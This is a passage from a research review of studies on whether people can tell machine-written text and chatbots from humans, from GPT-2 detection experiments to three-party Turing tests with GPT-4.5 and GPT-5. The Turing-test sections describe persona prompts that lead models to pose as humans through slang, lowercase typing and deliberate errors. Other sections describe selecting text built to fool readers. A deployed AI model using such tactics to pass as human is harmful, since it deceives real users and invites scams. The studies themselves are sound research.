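Readers' accuracy fell most for stories, dropping 14 points from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It fell less for recipes because readers had already been close to guessing. Their accuracy on GPT-2's recipes was 55%, which was not significantly above chance. Recipes follow a set form and use short commands, which leaves a model little room to go off topic.

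Readers didn't seem to realise how badly they were doing. They answered "definitely" about half the time with both models, although they had some ability to spot GPT-2 and none to spot GPT-3.

Readers' explanations suggest why. Clark and colleagues classified 150 of them from the GPT-3 experiment. Of these, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter concerned what the text meant. The rest were about what machines can or can't do. One reader wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Another thought that a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wants to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written the text. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same cues. For example, they took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person in one case and of a machine in another.

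OpenAI hoped in 2019 that nine months would give the public time to adapt. But in 2021, two years after GPT-2's announcement, many people still expected machines to write bad English, though that expectation was out of date.

Clark and colleagues then tried to correct these expectations by giving 1,170 new readers one of three kinds of short training. One group got written advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. The second practised on three passages and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The third saw each of those passages next to a human or machine counterpart written from the same prompt, and had to pick the machine-written one.

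Practice with examples worked best, but it raised accuracy only to 55%. It was the only training with a statistically significant effect overall, and the effect wasn't significant within any single genre. After the training, readers mentioned content twice as often and called 56% of passages human, down from 65%. They also became more confident than their accuracy justified, with the share of "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to 65%.

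The students in the experiment by Ippolito and colleagues reached 71% accuracy after ten examples, but they were judging GPT-2. They also worked through the examples as a group, while Clark's readers were online workers who practised alone for a few minutes. Either the better model or the lighter training could explain why Clark's readers scored lower.

### Finding the point where a machine takes over

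People often write an opening and let a model continue it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania turned this into an online game, Real or Fake Text. A player sees a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. Every passage begins with a human-written sentence. In about nine passages in ten, a model takes over at a random point and writes the rest, and the others are entirely human-written. The player stops at the first sentence that seems machine-written, and the game then reveals the answer. Players earn five points for picking the exact sentence where the model took over, one point less for each sentence of delay, and nothing for stopping too early.

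In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) tried the game on 200 Mechanical Turk workers, using news articles that Grover had continued. After the researchers removed the quarter of workers who failed an attention check, 15.8% of guesses were exactly right. On average, workers stopped about two sentences late. They didn't improve over ten rounds, despite seeing the right answer after each one. The researchers pointed out that the workers' pay didn't depend on being right.

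Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) recruited students from an artificial intelligence course in autumn 2021 for the main study in *Real or Fake Text?*. The students made more than 21,000 usable guesses, mostly about text from GPT-2. They found the exact sentence where the machine text began 23.4% of the time, against 10% for random guessing, and averaged 2.08 points per round, against 1.31 for random guessing. In rounds with machine text, they stopped on a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time. This measure is generous, because a player who always waited until the last sentence would score 100%.

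As a control, some passages switched to a completely different news article instead of to machine text. The researchers expected these switches to be trivially easy to spot, yet players averaged only 2.75 points on them. A score of 2.08 is therefore better than it looks, because it is about halfway between the score from guessing and the score on the control passages.

Students differed widely in skill, and some improved. One group received the same course credit whatever they scored, and got no better with practice. The group that did improve earned credit in proportion to their points and received a detailed guide to the errors that models make. It is unclear whether the guide or the reward caused the improvement, but in a survey afterwards, having read the guide was the best predictor of a student's score.

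The students' scores also varied with their reason for stopping. Those who stopped because a sentence defied common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier one scored about 2.5 points. Those who cited bad grammar scored 1.78, the lowest for any reason. This fits the results of Clark and colleagues, whose readers relied heavily on grammar and did badly.

Among GPT-2 texts, recipes were the hardest genre for Clark's readers to judge but the easiest for the students. Recipes in the game always began with the ingredients, so students could spot machine text that added something not on the list, such as cream. Students gave common-sense errors as their reason in 26% of cases for recipes but only 10% for news or stories. Clark's readers may have missed such errors because they were looking at spelling and style.

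The game also confirmed two earlier results. Students detected text from the smallest GPT-2 more easily than text from the largest. They also detected generated text more often when the model could choose from the whole vocabulary than when nucleus sampling restricted it to p = 0.4, as Ippolito and colleagues had predicted for low values of p.

A further round with GPT-3 didn't fit the pattern. Dugan and colleagues collected about 2,000 guesses in each of three genres and found no significant difference between GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2. They mainly blamed the format, because players who see one sentence at a time have less context, and detecting a small difference would take far more data. Another possible reason is that players were already scoring close to chance, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further. In that round they averaged between 1.36 and 1.74 points on GPT-2's stories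 and recipes, not far above the 1.31 that random guessing earned in the main study.

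## 2022 to 2024: why readers took machine text for human text

Clark's readers often cited spelling, grammar and tone to explain their judgments, but such explanations don't show which features influenced the readers or whether those features helped them tell human text from machine text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) measured both in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They then used the results to select machine-written texts that readers called human more often than texts written by people.

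### Profiles for dating, lodging and freelance work

The researchers chose self-descriptions because people rely on them to decide whom to date, hire or rent from. They collected profiles from the dating site OkCupid, the lodging site Airbnb and the freelance hiring site Guru, and trained language models further on each collection. GPT-2 wrote the AI-generated Airbnb profiles, and a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote those for the other two sites. In three main experiments, 4,000 people each judged 12 or 16 profiles of 30 to 90 words. Another 600 or so took part in three follow-ups.

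Accuracy in the main experiments was 50 to 52%. Half of the OkCupid readers could earn a $3 bonus, more than twice their basic fee, for judging at least 9 of 12 profiles correctly. Half of the Guru readers found out after every profile whether they had been right. Neither the money nor the feedback improved accuracy.

The readers weren't guessing at random, though, because they agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce. They scored 0.07 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) calls this "high agreement", but it is weak. Still, across tens of thousands of judgments, even weak agreement is clear evidence that readers shared some rules of thumb, and their accuracy shows that those rules helped little.

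To find the rules, Jakesch and colleagues measured about 180 features of the profiles and narrowed them down to 15. They then calculated how each feature changed the odds that readers would suspect a machine, and the odds that a machine had actually written the profile. In the table, a number above 1 means the feature raised the odds, and a number below 1 means it lowered them.

| Feature of the profile | Readers' suspicion | True source | Value as a cue |
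|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | Valid |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Valid |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Valid |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Reversed |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Reversed |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Reversed |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Reversed |
| First-person words | 0.93 | 0.99 | None |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | None |

Readers were more likely to think a person had written a profile if it mentioned a wife or a son, or used "I" and "my", but the models wrote this way about as often as people did. Contractions such as "I'm" misled readers, who took them as a sign of human writing even though the models used them more. Readers also tended to attribute bad grammar to machines, although people had made more of the errors. This tendency was slight, partly because these readers, like Clark's, disagreed about what an error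 meant.

The profiles contained weak clues to their origin. The researchers asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written them. Classifying a profile as machine-written if at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the readers who had judged the source directly. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that readers could have reached 58.8% by relying on these two cues alone. This somewhat overstates what a reader could do alone, because the method pooled the opinions of two or three people per profile.

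### Selecting the profiles that readers would trust

For the follow-ups, the researchers trained software to predict whether readers would call a profile human. It was right only about 58% of the time. The researchers had the same language models write many new profiles, and for each site the software selected the 20% most likely to pass as human, by its predictions. New readers then judged 100 of the selected profiles, mixed with 100 ordinary machine-written profiles and 100 human ones.

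Readers called the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary machine profiles and 51.7% for profiles that people had written. On Guru, the figure for the selected profiles was 71%.

These figures imply that readers would have been about 43% accurate on a test made up equally of the human profiles and the selected ones. The same readers were at chance on ordinary output from the same models, so selection alone pushed them below chance. Their habits could have been exploited all along, though this wasn't visible in a score of 50%.

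### ChatGPT's poems

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh found that readers scored below chance at telling AI poems from human ones. The researchers took five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five without selecting for quality. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, found that one of these imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing.

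According to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025), 1,634 people each judged ten poems, five by real poets and five AI imitations, and were right 46.6% of the time. With more than 16,000 judgments, chance can't explain a result 3.4 points below the 50% expected from guessing. Nature Asia's press release, *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, reports that the five poems readers were least likely to think human were all by real poets.

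In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told some of them that a person had written the poems and others that an AI had. They told the remaining 230 nothing, and asked them to guess after rating each poem whether a person or an AI had written it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed this last group's data in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). The group called 61% of the machine's poems human, compared with 55% of the human ones. Their accuracy was 47.3%, with a d′ of about −0.15, so they detected a difference between the two kinds of poem but had a slight tendency to label them the wrong way round. They also rated the machine's poems higher, at an average of 5.30 out of 7, against 4.18 for the human poems.

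Porter and Machery attributed both results to the difficulty of the human poems. ChatGPT's poems state their mood and theme plainly, so people who seldom read poetry enjoy them more. These readers expect to prefer human work, so they take their enjoyment as a sign of a human author. When a poem by Eliot confuses them, they think a machine wrote it. In the first experiment, readers wrote "doesn't make sense" and similar comments more often about the human poems. Nonsense was a valid cue for machine text in the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied, but it misled readers of these poems.

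The reanalysis by Chen and colleagues supports a link between enjoying a poem and judging it to be human. After allowing for differences between readers and between poems, each extra point for quality was associated with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of the answer "human". The link was equally strong for machine and human poems.

It is unclear whether readers believe a person wrote a poem because they enjoy it, or enjoy it more because they already believe a person wrote it. Telling readers that a poet rather than an AI had written the poems raised their ratings by 0.81 points. Among readers who were not told who wrote the poems, the gap was almost the same: they rated poems they believed were human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were machine-written.

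Enjoyment also can't fully explain the readers' answers. Each additional point for quality went with 11.5 percentage points more "human" answers. The machine's poems scored 1.12 points higher for quality, which would predict a lead of about 13 percentage points, but they led by only 6. If the link between quality and "human" answers holds across poems as it does within them, readers must also have picked up on something that pointed to the right answer.

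### Rival explanations

The choice of human poems may have produced the low score. Davis calls them "rather difficult and spiky" and suggests repeating the experiment with more accessible poets such as Longfellow, Tennyson and Robert Frost. The poet Jen Benka also objects to the narrow choice of poets in Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*. On this view, the 46.6% is mostly a result of using fifty hard poems and may not apply to human poetry in general. The profile experiments fit this explanation, because Jakesch and colleagues drew their human texts at random and found accuracy at chance rather than below it.

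Benka also points out that Porter and Machery themselves say readers found the task very hard and answered partly at random. Random answering can't explain a below-chance score, because it moves accuracy towards 50%. If half the answers were random, the other half must have been only about 43% accurate.

Marklová and colleagues' Czech experiment deals with part of the selection problem. They cut 16 published poems at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 to write one more stanza for each. Readers judged either the machine's stanza or the poet's own next stanza, so both versions continued the same poem. The researchers used GPT-4.5's first attempt, unedited. The 126 readers were right 45.8% of the time. The researchers call this chance level, but the 95% confidence interval of 43.3 to 48.3% excludes 50%.

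The result differed sharply between the two kinds of poetry in the experiment:

| Poems | Readers' accuracy | "Makes sense": machine | "Makes sense": human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern verse | 40.2% | 2.49 | 1.61 |
| Nonsense verse | 51.4% | 1.80 | 1.71 |

Readers fell below chance only where the machine's stanzas made noticeably more sense to them than the poets' did, as Porter and Machery's explanation predicts. But this comparison covers only two genres, which differ in other ways too. Readers also seem to have seen each stanza without the lines before it, which may have made the human stanzas harder to follow, since the poets wrote them as parts of longer poems.

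An experiment in Hebrew found no such reversal. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) coached GPT-4 for seven months through repeated criticism and revision, as in a poetry workshop. They then showed 18 of its poems and 20 by established poets to fifty humanities students and graduates, who judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of GPT-4's to be human. Their accuracy was 51%, with an interval of 45 to 57%, so the experiment was too small to rule out a shortfall like the one Porter and Machery found. It does suggest that readers don't always score well below chance when the human poems are by established poets.

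Another explanation is that readers had the wrong idea of what ChatGPT writes. Davis noticed that nearly all of its poems used the same few forms. He proposed classifying a poem as machine-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of both the machine's poems and the human ones. The human poems it misclassifies are the five sonnets by Shakespeare and one poem by Allen Ginsberg.

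Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, so it would probably do less well on new ones. When he tried it on an anthology of 702 human-written poems, it classified 85% of them correctly, but this only tests how often it mistakes human poems for AI ones. Even so, the original poems contained strong evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote them, and readers missed it. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* repeats Porter's comment that Emily Dickinson sometimes breaks her rhyme scheme on purpose and that the imitations of her never did.

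People who read more poetry did no better in Porter and Machery's experiments, which makes sense if what readers lacked was familiarity with ChatGPT. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that people who often use language models for their own writing are good at detecting machine-written articles, even without training. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* points out that most other people have probably never seriously tested their skill, so nothing corrects their expectations. Davis believes that readers would have scored very highly after seeing five examples of each kind. He didn't test this, and feedback on a dozen profiles had not helped the readers on Guru, but a rhyme scheme is much easier to notice than anything in those profiles.

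These explanations can all be true at once. Davis's proposed experiment with more accessible poets would help separate them. If readers mistake difficulty for machine incoherence, accessible human poems should bring accuracy back to at least 50%. If readers also don't know that ChatGPT rhymes almost everything, accuracy should stay well below the 88% his rule achieves.

### From a low score to an exploitable cue

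Jakesch and colleagues showed that readers' habits can be used to fool new readers, by selecting profiles that matched those habits and testing them on new people. The poetry experiments didn't include that step, so their below-chance scores don't show that the same cue would fool new readers with new poems. Picking the best-liked machine poems might well fool more readers, but the gain could be small if people enjoy a poem because they believe a human wrote it, more than the other way around.

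Readers who score well can still have misleading habits. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures and got about 60% right. After similar adjustments, people were 22 points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, and this held equally for AI and human pictures. Other cues kept their overall accuracy above chance.

### Why correcting one cue doesn't help for long

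Someone who knows what readers trust can easily supply it. A prompt can ask for contractions and a mention of the children, or a program can write hundreds of profiles and keep only the most convincing. This works as long as many readers share the same habit, since otherwise a detail that reassured one would alarm another, and as long as the habit doesn't change before someone can use it. Even slight agreement among readers (0.07), and software that predicted their answers only 58% of the time, were enough to raise the share of "human" answers by 14 points.

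A deceiver could also exploit the cues that do indicate machine text. Raters called only about 13% of the machine-written profiles repetitive and about 14% nonsensical, so a deceiver could discard all of those and still have most of the output left. Readers who had learned to rely on those two cues alone would then have to guess again.

Readers gain little just by dropping a bad cue. Someone who stops taking family stories as a sign of a human writer is harder to manipulate, but still needs a cue that does distinguish human text from machine text. Reversing a cue, such as treating grammatical errors as a sign of human writing, helps only until someone prompts the model to include errors.

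Cues also go out of date when nobody is trying to deceive. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared essays by 240 people with 120 by four ChatGPT models, all answering the same exam question. The models used a more varied vocabulary than the people, and the two newest models differed most from them. In earlier studies they review, older models often used a less varied vocabulary than people. A narrow vocabulary, which could have helped readers recognize some older models, would therefore have misled them about the newer ones.

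Davis's rhyme rule would still have helped readers somewhat in 2025, when GPT-4.5 added rhymes to Czech free verse. But it would have missed GPT-4's Hebrew poems, which were free verse, and Tohar and colleagues couldn't teach the model to rhyme consistently.

But making text sound more human doesn't always fool readers. In *A moral Turing test*, people judged moral opinions that researchers had reworked to seem less machine-like, and still identified the machine's opinions more often than chance. They did so even though they relied on first-person wording, the cue that had misled readers of the profiles.

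Jakesch and colleagues suggest that developers give AI text a recognisable "accent", a way of writing that people would notice without effort. This would give readers a valid cue that stayed the same across models, but only those whose developers took part. A model without the accent might fool people more easily than before, because readers would learn to take its absence as a sign of a human author.

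## 2023 to 2026: Turing tests with large language models

An interrogator can ask questions to get cues that a written text may not contain. In the 1995 Loebner Prize, programs did considerably worse once judges could ask anything. From 2023, researchers tested large language models with live questioning. Within two years, interrogators were picking one of these models as the human more often than the real people it competed against.

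### "Human or Not?"

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an online game that matched each player with either another player or a language model and asked them to guess which. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the game's first month, when more than 1.5 million people played and made over 10 million guesses. Each chat lasted two minutes. The two sides took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent only four or five messages.

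The company ran its bots on several models, including GPT-4 and its own Jurassic-2, and gave each bot a character. Maria, a 42-year-old production worker in Rio de Janeiro, was witty and bad at maths, and never used capital letters. Henry, a vet in Honolulu, rudely sent people to Google when they asked for facts. The bots also received local news and weather reports, in case a player asked about that day's events. They replied at roughly the speed of human typing, and some left the chat if a player was offensive.

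Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, 73% with human partners and 60% with bots. They called 27% of their human partners bots, so if they had been unable to tell bots from humans, they would have caught about 27% of the bots, less than half as many as they did. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% as not much higher than chance, but that compares it with 50%, which is the wrong baseline for bots alone. With an equal mix of humans and bots, players would have been right 66.5% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.87.

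Bots may have been easier to tell from people than these figures suggest, because many human players pretended to be bots. AI21 Labs had tried to discourage this by not showing players what their partners had guessed. The short messages also left little room for difficult questions. The game had no deliberately bad bot as a control, so its results don't show how many errors came from inattentive players.

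Deliberate spelling mistakes seem to have helped the bots pass as human. In 26,000 conversations that included a comment about spelling, players identified the bot only 54.7% of the time. Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players noticed a mistake and concluded that their partner was human.

### The first public test of GPT-4

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, set up a slower game for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. Interrogators had five minutes and could send messages of up to 300 characters. The interrogator and witness roles were separate, so interrogators didn't have to spend time proving they were human. Human witnesses were told to convince the interrogator that they were human.

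Volunteers found the game through social media and could play as often as they liked. The researchers excluded about 2,100 games in which the interrogator had met only machines in the previous three rounds, because this might lead someone to expect another machine. That left 4,730 games.

Jones and Bergen tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Their matching program favoured the combinations that were doing best, so the least successful ones appeared in few games.

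| Witness | Games | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 793 | 66% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 855 | 50% |
| GPT-4, second-best prompt | 90 | 39% |
| GPT-4, a prompt from "Human or Not?" | 43 | 21% |
| GPT-4, worst prompt | 18 | 6% |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 79 | 20% |
| ELIZA | 171 | 22% |

GPT-4's pass rate depended heavily on its prompt, and with several prompts it passed less often than ELIZA. The most successful prompt described someone young and "kind of sassy" who had heard about the game on TikTok and wasn't going to try very hard to seem human. The model was to type mostly in lowercase, never write a full sentence where a word or two would do, and avoid overdoing the slang and misspellings, especially at the start of a conversation. It was also to be bad at maths, know few languages and admit when it didn't know something, because an interrogator could otherwise have exposed it by asking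 for something that few people can do.

Small changes to this prompt lowered GPT-4's pass rate. When Jones and Bergen told the model to make fewer spelling and grammar errors, it passed in 35% of 57 games. With the original instructions but a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, it passed in 30% of 80 games. The version with more errors had a higher pass rate in all three comparisons, though one comparison included a version with only 16 games. Temperature had no consistent effect across prompts.

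The prompt from "Human or Not?" did much worse here than AI21 Labs' bots had done in their own game, where they passed 40% of the time. It was used in only 43 games, but the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate, 11 to 35%, still excludes 40%. The longer conversations may have helped interrogators, but the gap could also be because this was only one of the many prompts AI21 Labs had used, or because the interrogators were different people.

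GPT-4's 50% pass rate also needs adjusting for practice, because interrogators improved as they played more games. Of the 855 games with the best prompt, 709 were the interrogator's first, compared with only 308 of the 793 games with human witnesses. Counting only first games is fairer and gives a smaller gap, with GPT-4 passing 51% of the time and humans 63%.

### The controlled two-party test

The 2024 experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* removed most of these complications. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and each person played once. One group served as human witnesses, and the researchers randomly assigned everyone else to question one of them, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Both GPT models used the best prompt from the public test, with a few changes, such as describing the witness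 as a Prolific worker.

GPT-4 passed 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and humans 67%. GPT-3.5's result is hard to explain, because it had passed only 14% of 28 games in the public test with nearly the same prompt. The new interrogators don't seem to have been more gullible in general, since ELIZA's pass rate was 22% in both tests.

Jones and Bergen had decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if interrogators called ELIZA human significantly less than half the time but did not do so for GPT-4. GPT-4 met that definition, but the paper's title overstates the result, because interrogators judged real humans to be human significantly more often than GPT-4. If half the conversations had been with humans and half with GPT-4, interrogators would have been right 56.5% of the time, the average of their 67% accuracy for humans and 46% for GPT-4.

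The published version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, from June 2025, adds a repeat of the experiment in which undergraduates questioned a newer model, GPT-4o, given the same prompt. GPT-4o passed 77% of the time and humans 71%, which fits the title better than the earlier result did. The main claim is also softer in the new abstract, where the results show a machine passing the two-party test "on some interpretations".

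Putting the two-party tests on the same scale shows how the interrogators' advantage shrank:

| Test | Machine | Machine's pass rate | Human pass rate | Accuracy on an equal mix | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?" | Various bots | 40% | 73% | 66.5% | 0.87 |
| Public test | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Controlled test | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 56.5% | 0.34 |
| Undergraduate repeat | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | 47% | −0.19 |

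The time limits and the interrogators changed along with the models, so the whole decline can't be attributed to better models. The human pass rate barely changed, so almost all of the decline came from machines passing more often. Jones and Bergen expected people to mistake humans for machines more often as their opinion of AI rose, but these four tests show no clear sign of that.

### The three-party test

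In earlier three-party tests, where the machine competes directly with a real person, interrogators had correctly identified older models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the journal PNAS published it in May 2026 with an additional, longer test.

The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates from their university and 158 people through Prolific. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as a witness. In each round, the interrogator had up to five minutes to talk to two witnesses on a split screen. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

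They tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, each with and without a persona prompt. They had chosen this prompt and these two models in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona prompt served as baselines.

| Machine | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
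| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games among both undergraduates and Prolific workers. Each interrogator met this version only once, so its 73% win rate can't be explained by a few easily fooled people playing repeatedly. LLaMa won 56% of its games overall. It beat the human witnesses when Prolific workers were judging, but undergraduates were split almost evenly.

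The undergraduates did better against every machine. This may be because they knew what to ask fellow students, such as where to get lunch on campus. But they were also more accurate with nearly every type of question, so Jones and Bergen think they may simply have been better interrogators.

Jones and Bergen explain how a machine can seem more human than a person does. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI system. A machine can match the first idea better than a particular human does, or differ more from the second. Even ELIZA benefited from this, because by 2025 people associated AI with politeness. One interrogator picked it as the human because "I don't think AI would be so rude", though ELIZA was rude because it understood nothing.

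"Indistinguishable" is the wrong word for GPT-4.5, because it won 73% of its games, which means interrogators were reliably wrong about it rather than guessing. Some might object that it therefore didn't pass the test. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, and some would regularly win against others because of their personality or way of writing. That is a reasonable defence of calling the result a pass. For someone trying to find out whether a stranger is real, a machine that wins 73% of games is a bigger problem than one that wins 50%.

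### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific and extended every game to fifteen minutes, because five minutes might be too short to expose a good imitation. The median conversation rose to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, LLaMa 56% of 151, and ELIZA 17% of 95. GPT-5's result was only just significantly above 50%, with a confidence interval of about 51 to 67%. Even with three times as long, the interrogators couldn't reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from the human.

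Having fifteen minutes instead of five may have helped interrogators a little. GPT-5's win rate was well below GPT-4.5's 76% with Prolific workers, but both the model and the time limit had changed. LLaMa allows a better comparison because it was tested in both versions. Its win rate with Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators were also more accurate against LLaMa in longer conversations, but within the fifteen-minute test, exchanging more messages made no difference.

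### What the persona prompt did

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. The prompt without a persona already introduced the task as a Turing test and set the model the goal of convincing the interrogator it was human. It also included the instructions for human witnesses, recent news, and details that participants would share, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

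A few lines about a character can't teach a model how such a person talks, so GPT-4.5 must already have been able to write that way from its training, and it used that ability when prompted to. The prompt alone didn't determine the result, since LLaMa had the same prompt and won less often. Without the prompt, the models had the goal but didn't work out how to achieve it. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen also distinguished between being able to appear human and being able to figure out what that takes.

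A failed Turing test is weak evidence that a model can't pass one, because the result can depend on the prompt. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. A researcher who had tried only that version could have concluded that one of the most capable models of early 2025 was no more convincing than a program from 1966. GPT-4o won 21% of its three-party games without a persona, but undergraduates in the two-party test had called it human 77% of the time when it had one. The two designs are too different for an exact comparison, but they would have led to opposite conclusions about the model.

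The people who wrote the prompts deserve some of the credit for the models passing. Jones and Bergen had developed their earlier prompt by revising it in light of transcripts and verdicts from the public test. They argue that this doesn't invalidate the result, because every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no persona prompt. A model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI.

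If a Turing test is meant to measure a machine's intelligence, it matters that a human thought of the character the model played. It matters much less to someone chatting with a stranger online, because a scammer can write a prompt too. Jones told UC San Diego that getting these models to pass is "relatively easy".

The persona also resembles Eugene Goostman, whose age and foreign language excused his mistakes, in that a shy teenager who types in fragments has an excuse for saying little. Jones and Bergen respond that such excuses can't fully explain success in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person answering at the same time.

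The human witnesses had no such persona, however. Jones and Bergen suggest they might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. If the advantage came from seeming younger and more casual than the human witnesses, it should have been smaller among undergraduates, whose average age was 21, than among Prolific workers, whose average age was 39. GPT-4.5's win rate was lower among undergraduates, but so was the win rate of every machine without a persona. Settling the matter would require giving human witnesses the same instructions as GPT-4.5.

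### A test in Finnish

Jones and Bergen ran all their tests in English, with mostly or entirely American participants. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finland. Much less training text exists in Finnish than in English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns. The researchers preregistered their prediction that judges would identify the machine more often than chance.

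They used ChatGPT 5.2, the newest model in any of these tests, and had it write its own persona prompt. They gave it the description of the experiment that human participants received and asked for a prompt that would help a language model play its part credibly. They added only an instruction to roughly match the length of the human's answer.

In May 2026, 36 people each completed two games, one as the judge and one as the human witness. Judges wrote a question, saw the two answers side by side, and chose the one they thought was human. They gave a final verdict after at least three questions, and asked about five on average. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

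Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because those judges chose the lowest confidence rating. ChatGPT 5.2 passed under the rule set in advance because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance.

That rule is easier to satisfy with few games. Excluding undecided verdicts, the judges were right 52% of the time, with an interval of 35 to 67%, so their true accuracy could have been as high as two in three. The experiment also didn't include ELIZA as a check on whether judges would catch a poor imitation. It gives no good reason to think Finnish protected people from being fooled, but it can't show that the model did as well as it would have in English.

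The judges gave reasons for their choices, and when they relied on language, most often on colloquial Finnish, they were wrong significantly more often than right. One judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial word form that the researchers translate as "gonna". Such details might once have indicated a Finnish speaker, but ChatGPT 5.2 could produce them too. Judges did better when they considered how a witness described personal memories and feelings.

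The self-written prompt bears on Bergen's distinction because it suggests that ChatGPT 5.2 could work out how to appear human, at least when someone asked it to before the game. Jones and Bergen never asked GPT-4.5 to write its own persona, so the difference may come from the procedure rather than the model.

### Imitating a particular person

In all these tests the machine could invent any character that seemed human. Wellyanto and colleagues at the University of Illinois made the task harder with the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to pass as a specific person to an interrogator who knows that person.

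The interrogator, the real person and the impersonator discuss a set problem in a shared chat room for up to ten minutes, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Setting the problem keeps the interrogator from asking questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would immediately expose the impersonator. It also makes the test less open than Turing's, much as the restricted topics did at the first Loebner contest.

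The researchers built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors. It combined a language model with a search tool that retrieved relevant passages from ten years of the author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part. In one version, the interrogator had to choose between the author and the system, and picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. In the other, a friend took the author's place and tried to imitate the author, and interrogators picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

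Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 rounds, the confidence interval for recognising the real author runs from 43 to 82%, so friends could usually recognise the author or could choose the system more often. The interval for the 7 out of 10 result is even wider, at 40 to 89%. Both results also concern a single person with an unusually long record of messages, and another person might be much harder or easier to copy.

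Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The machine imitations did not fool the acquaintances but did far better with strangers, who did not know the volunteer.

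## Questioning a partner compared with reading a transcript

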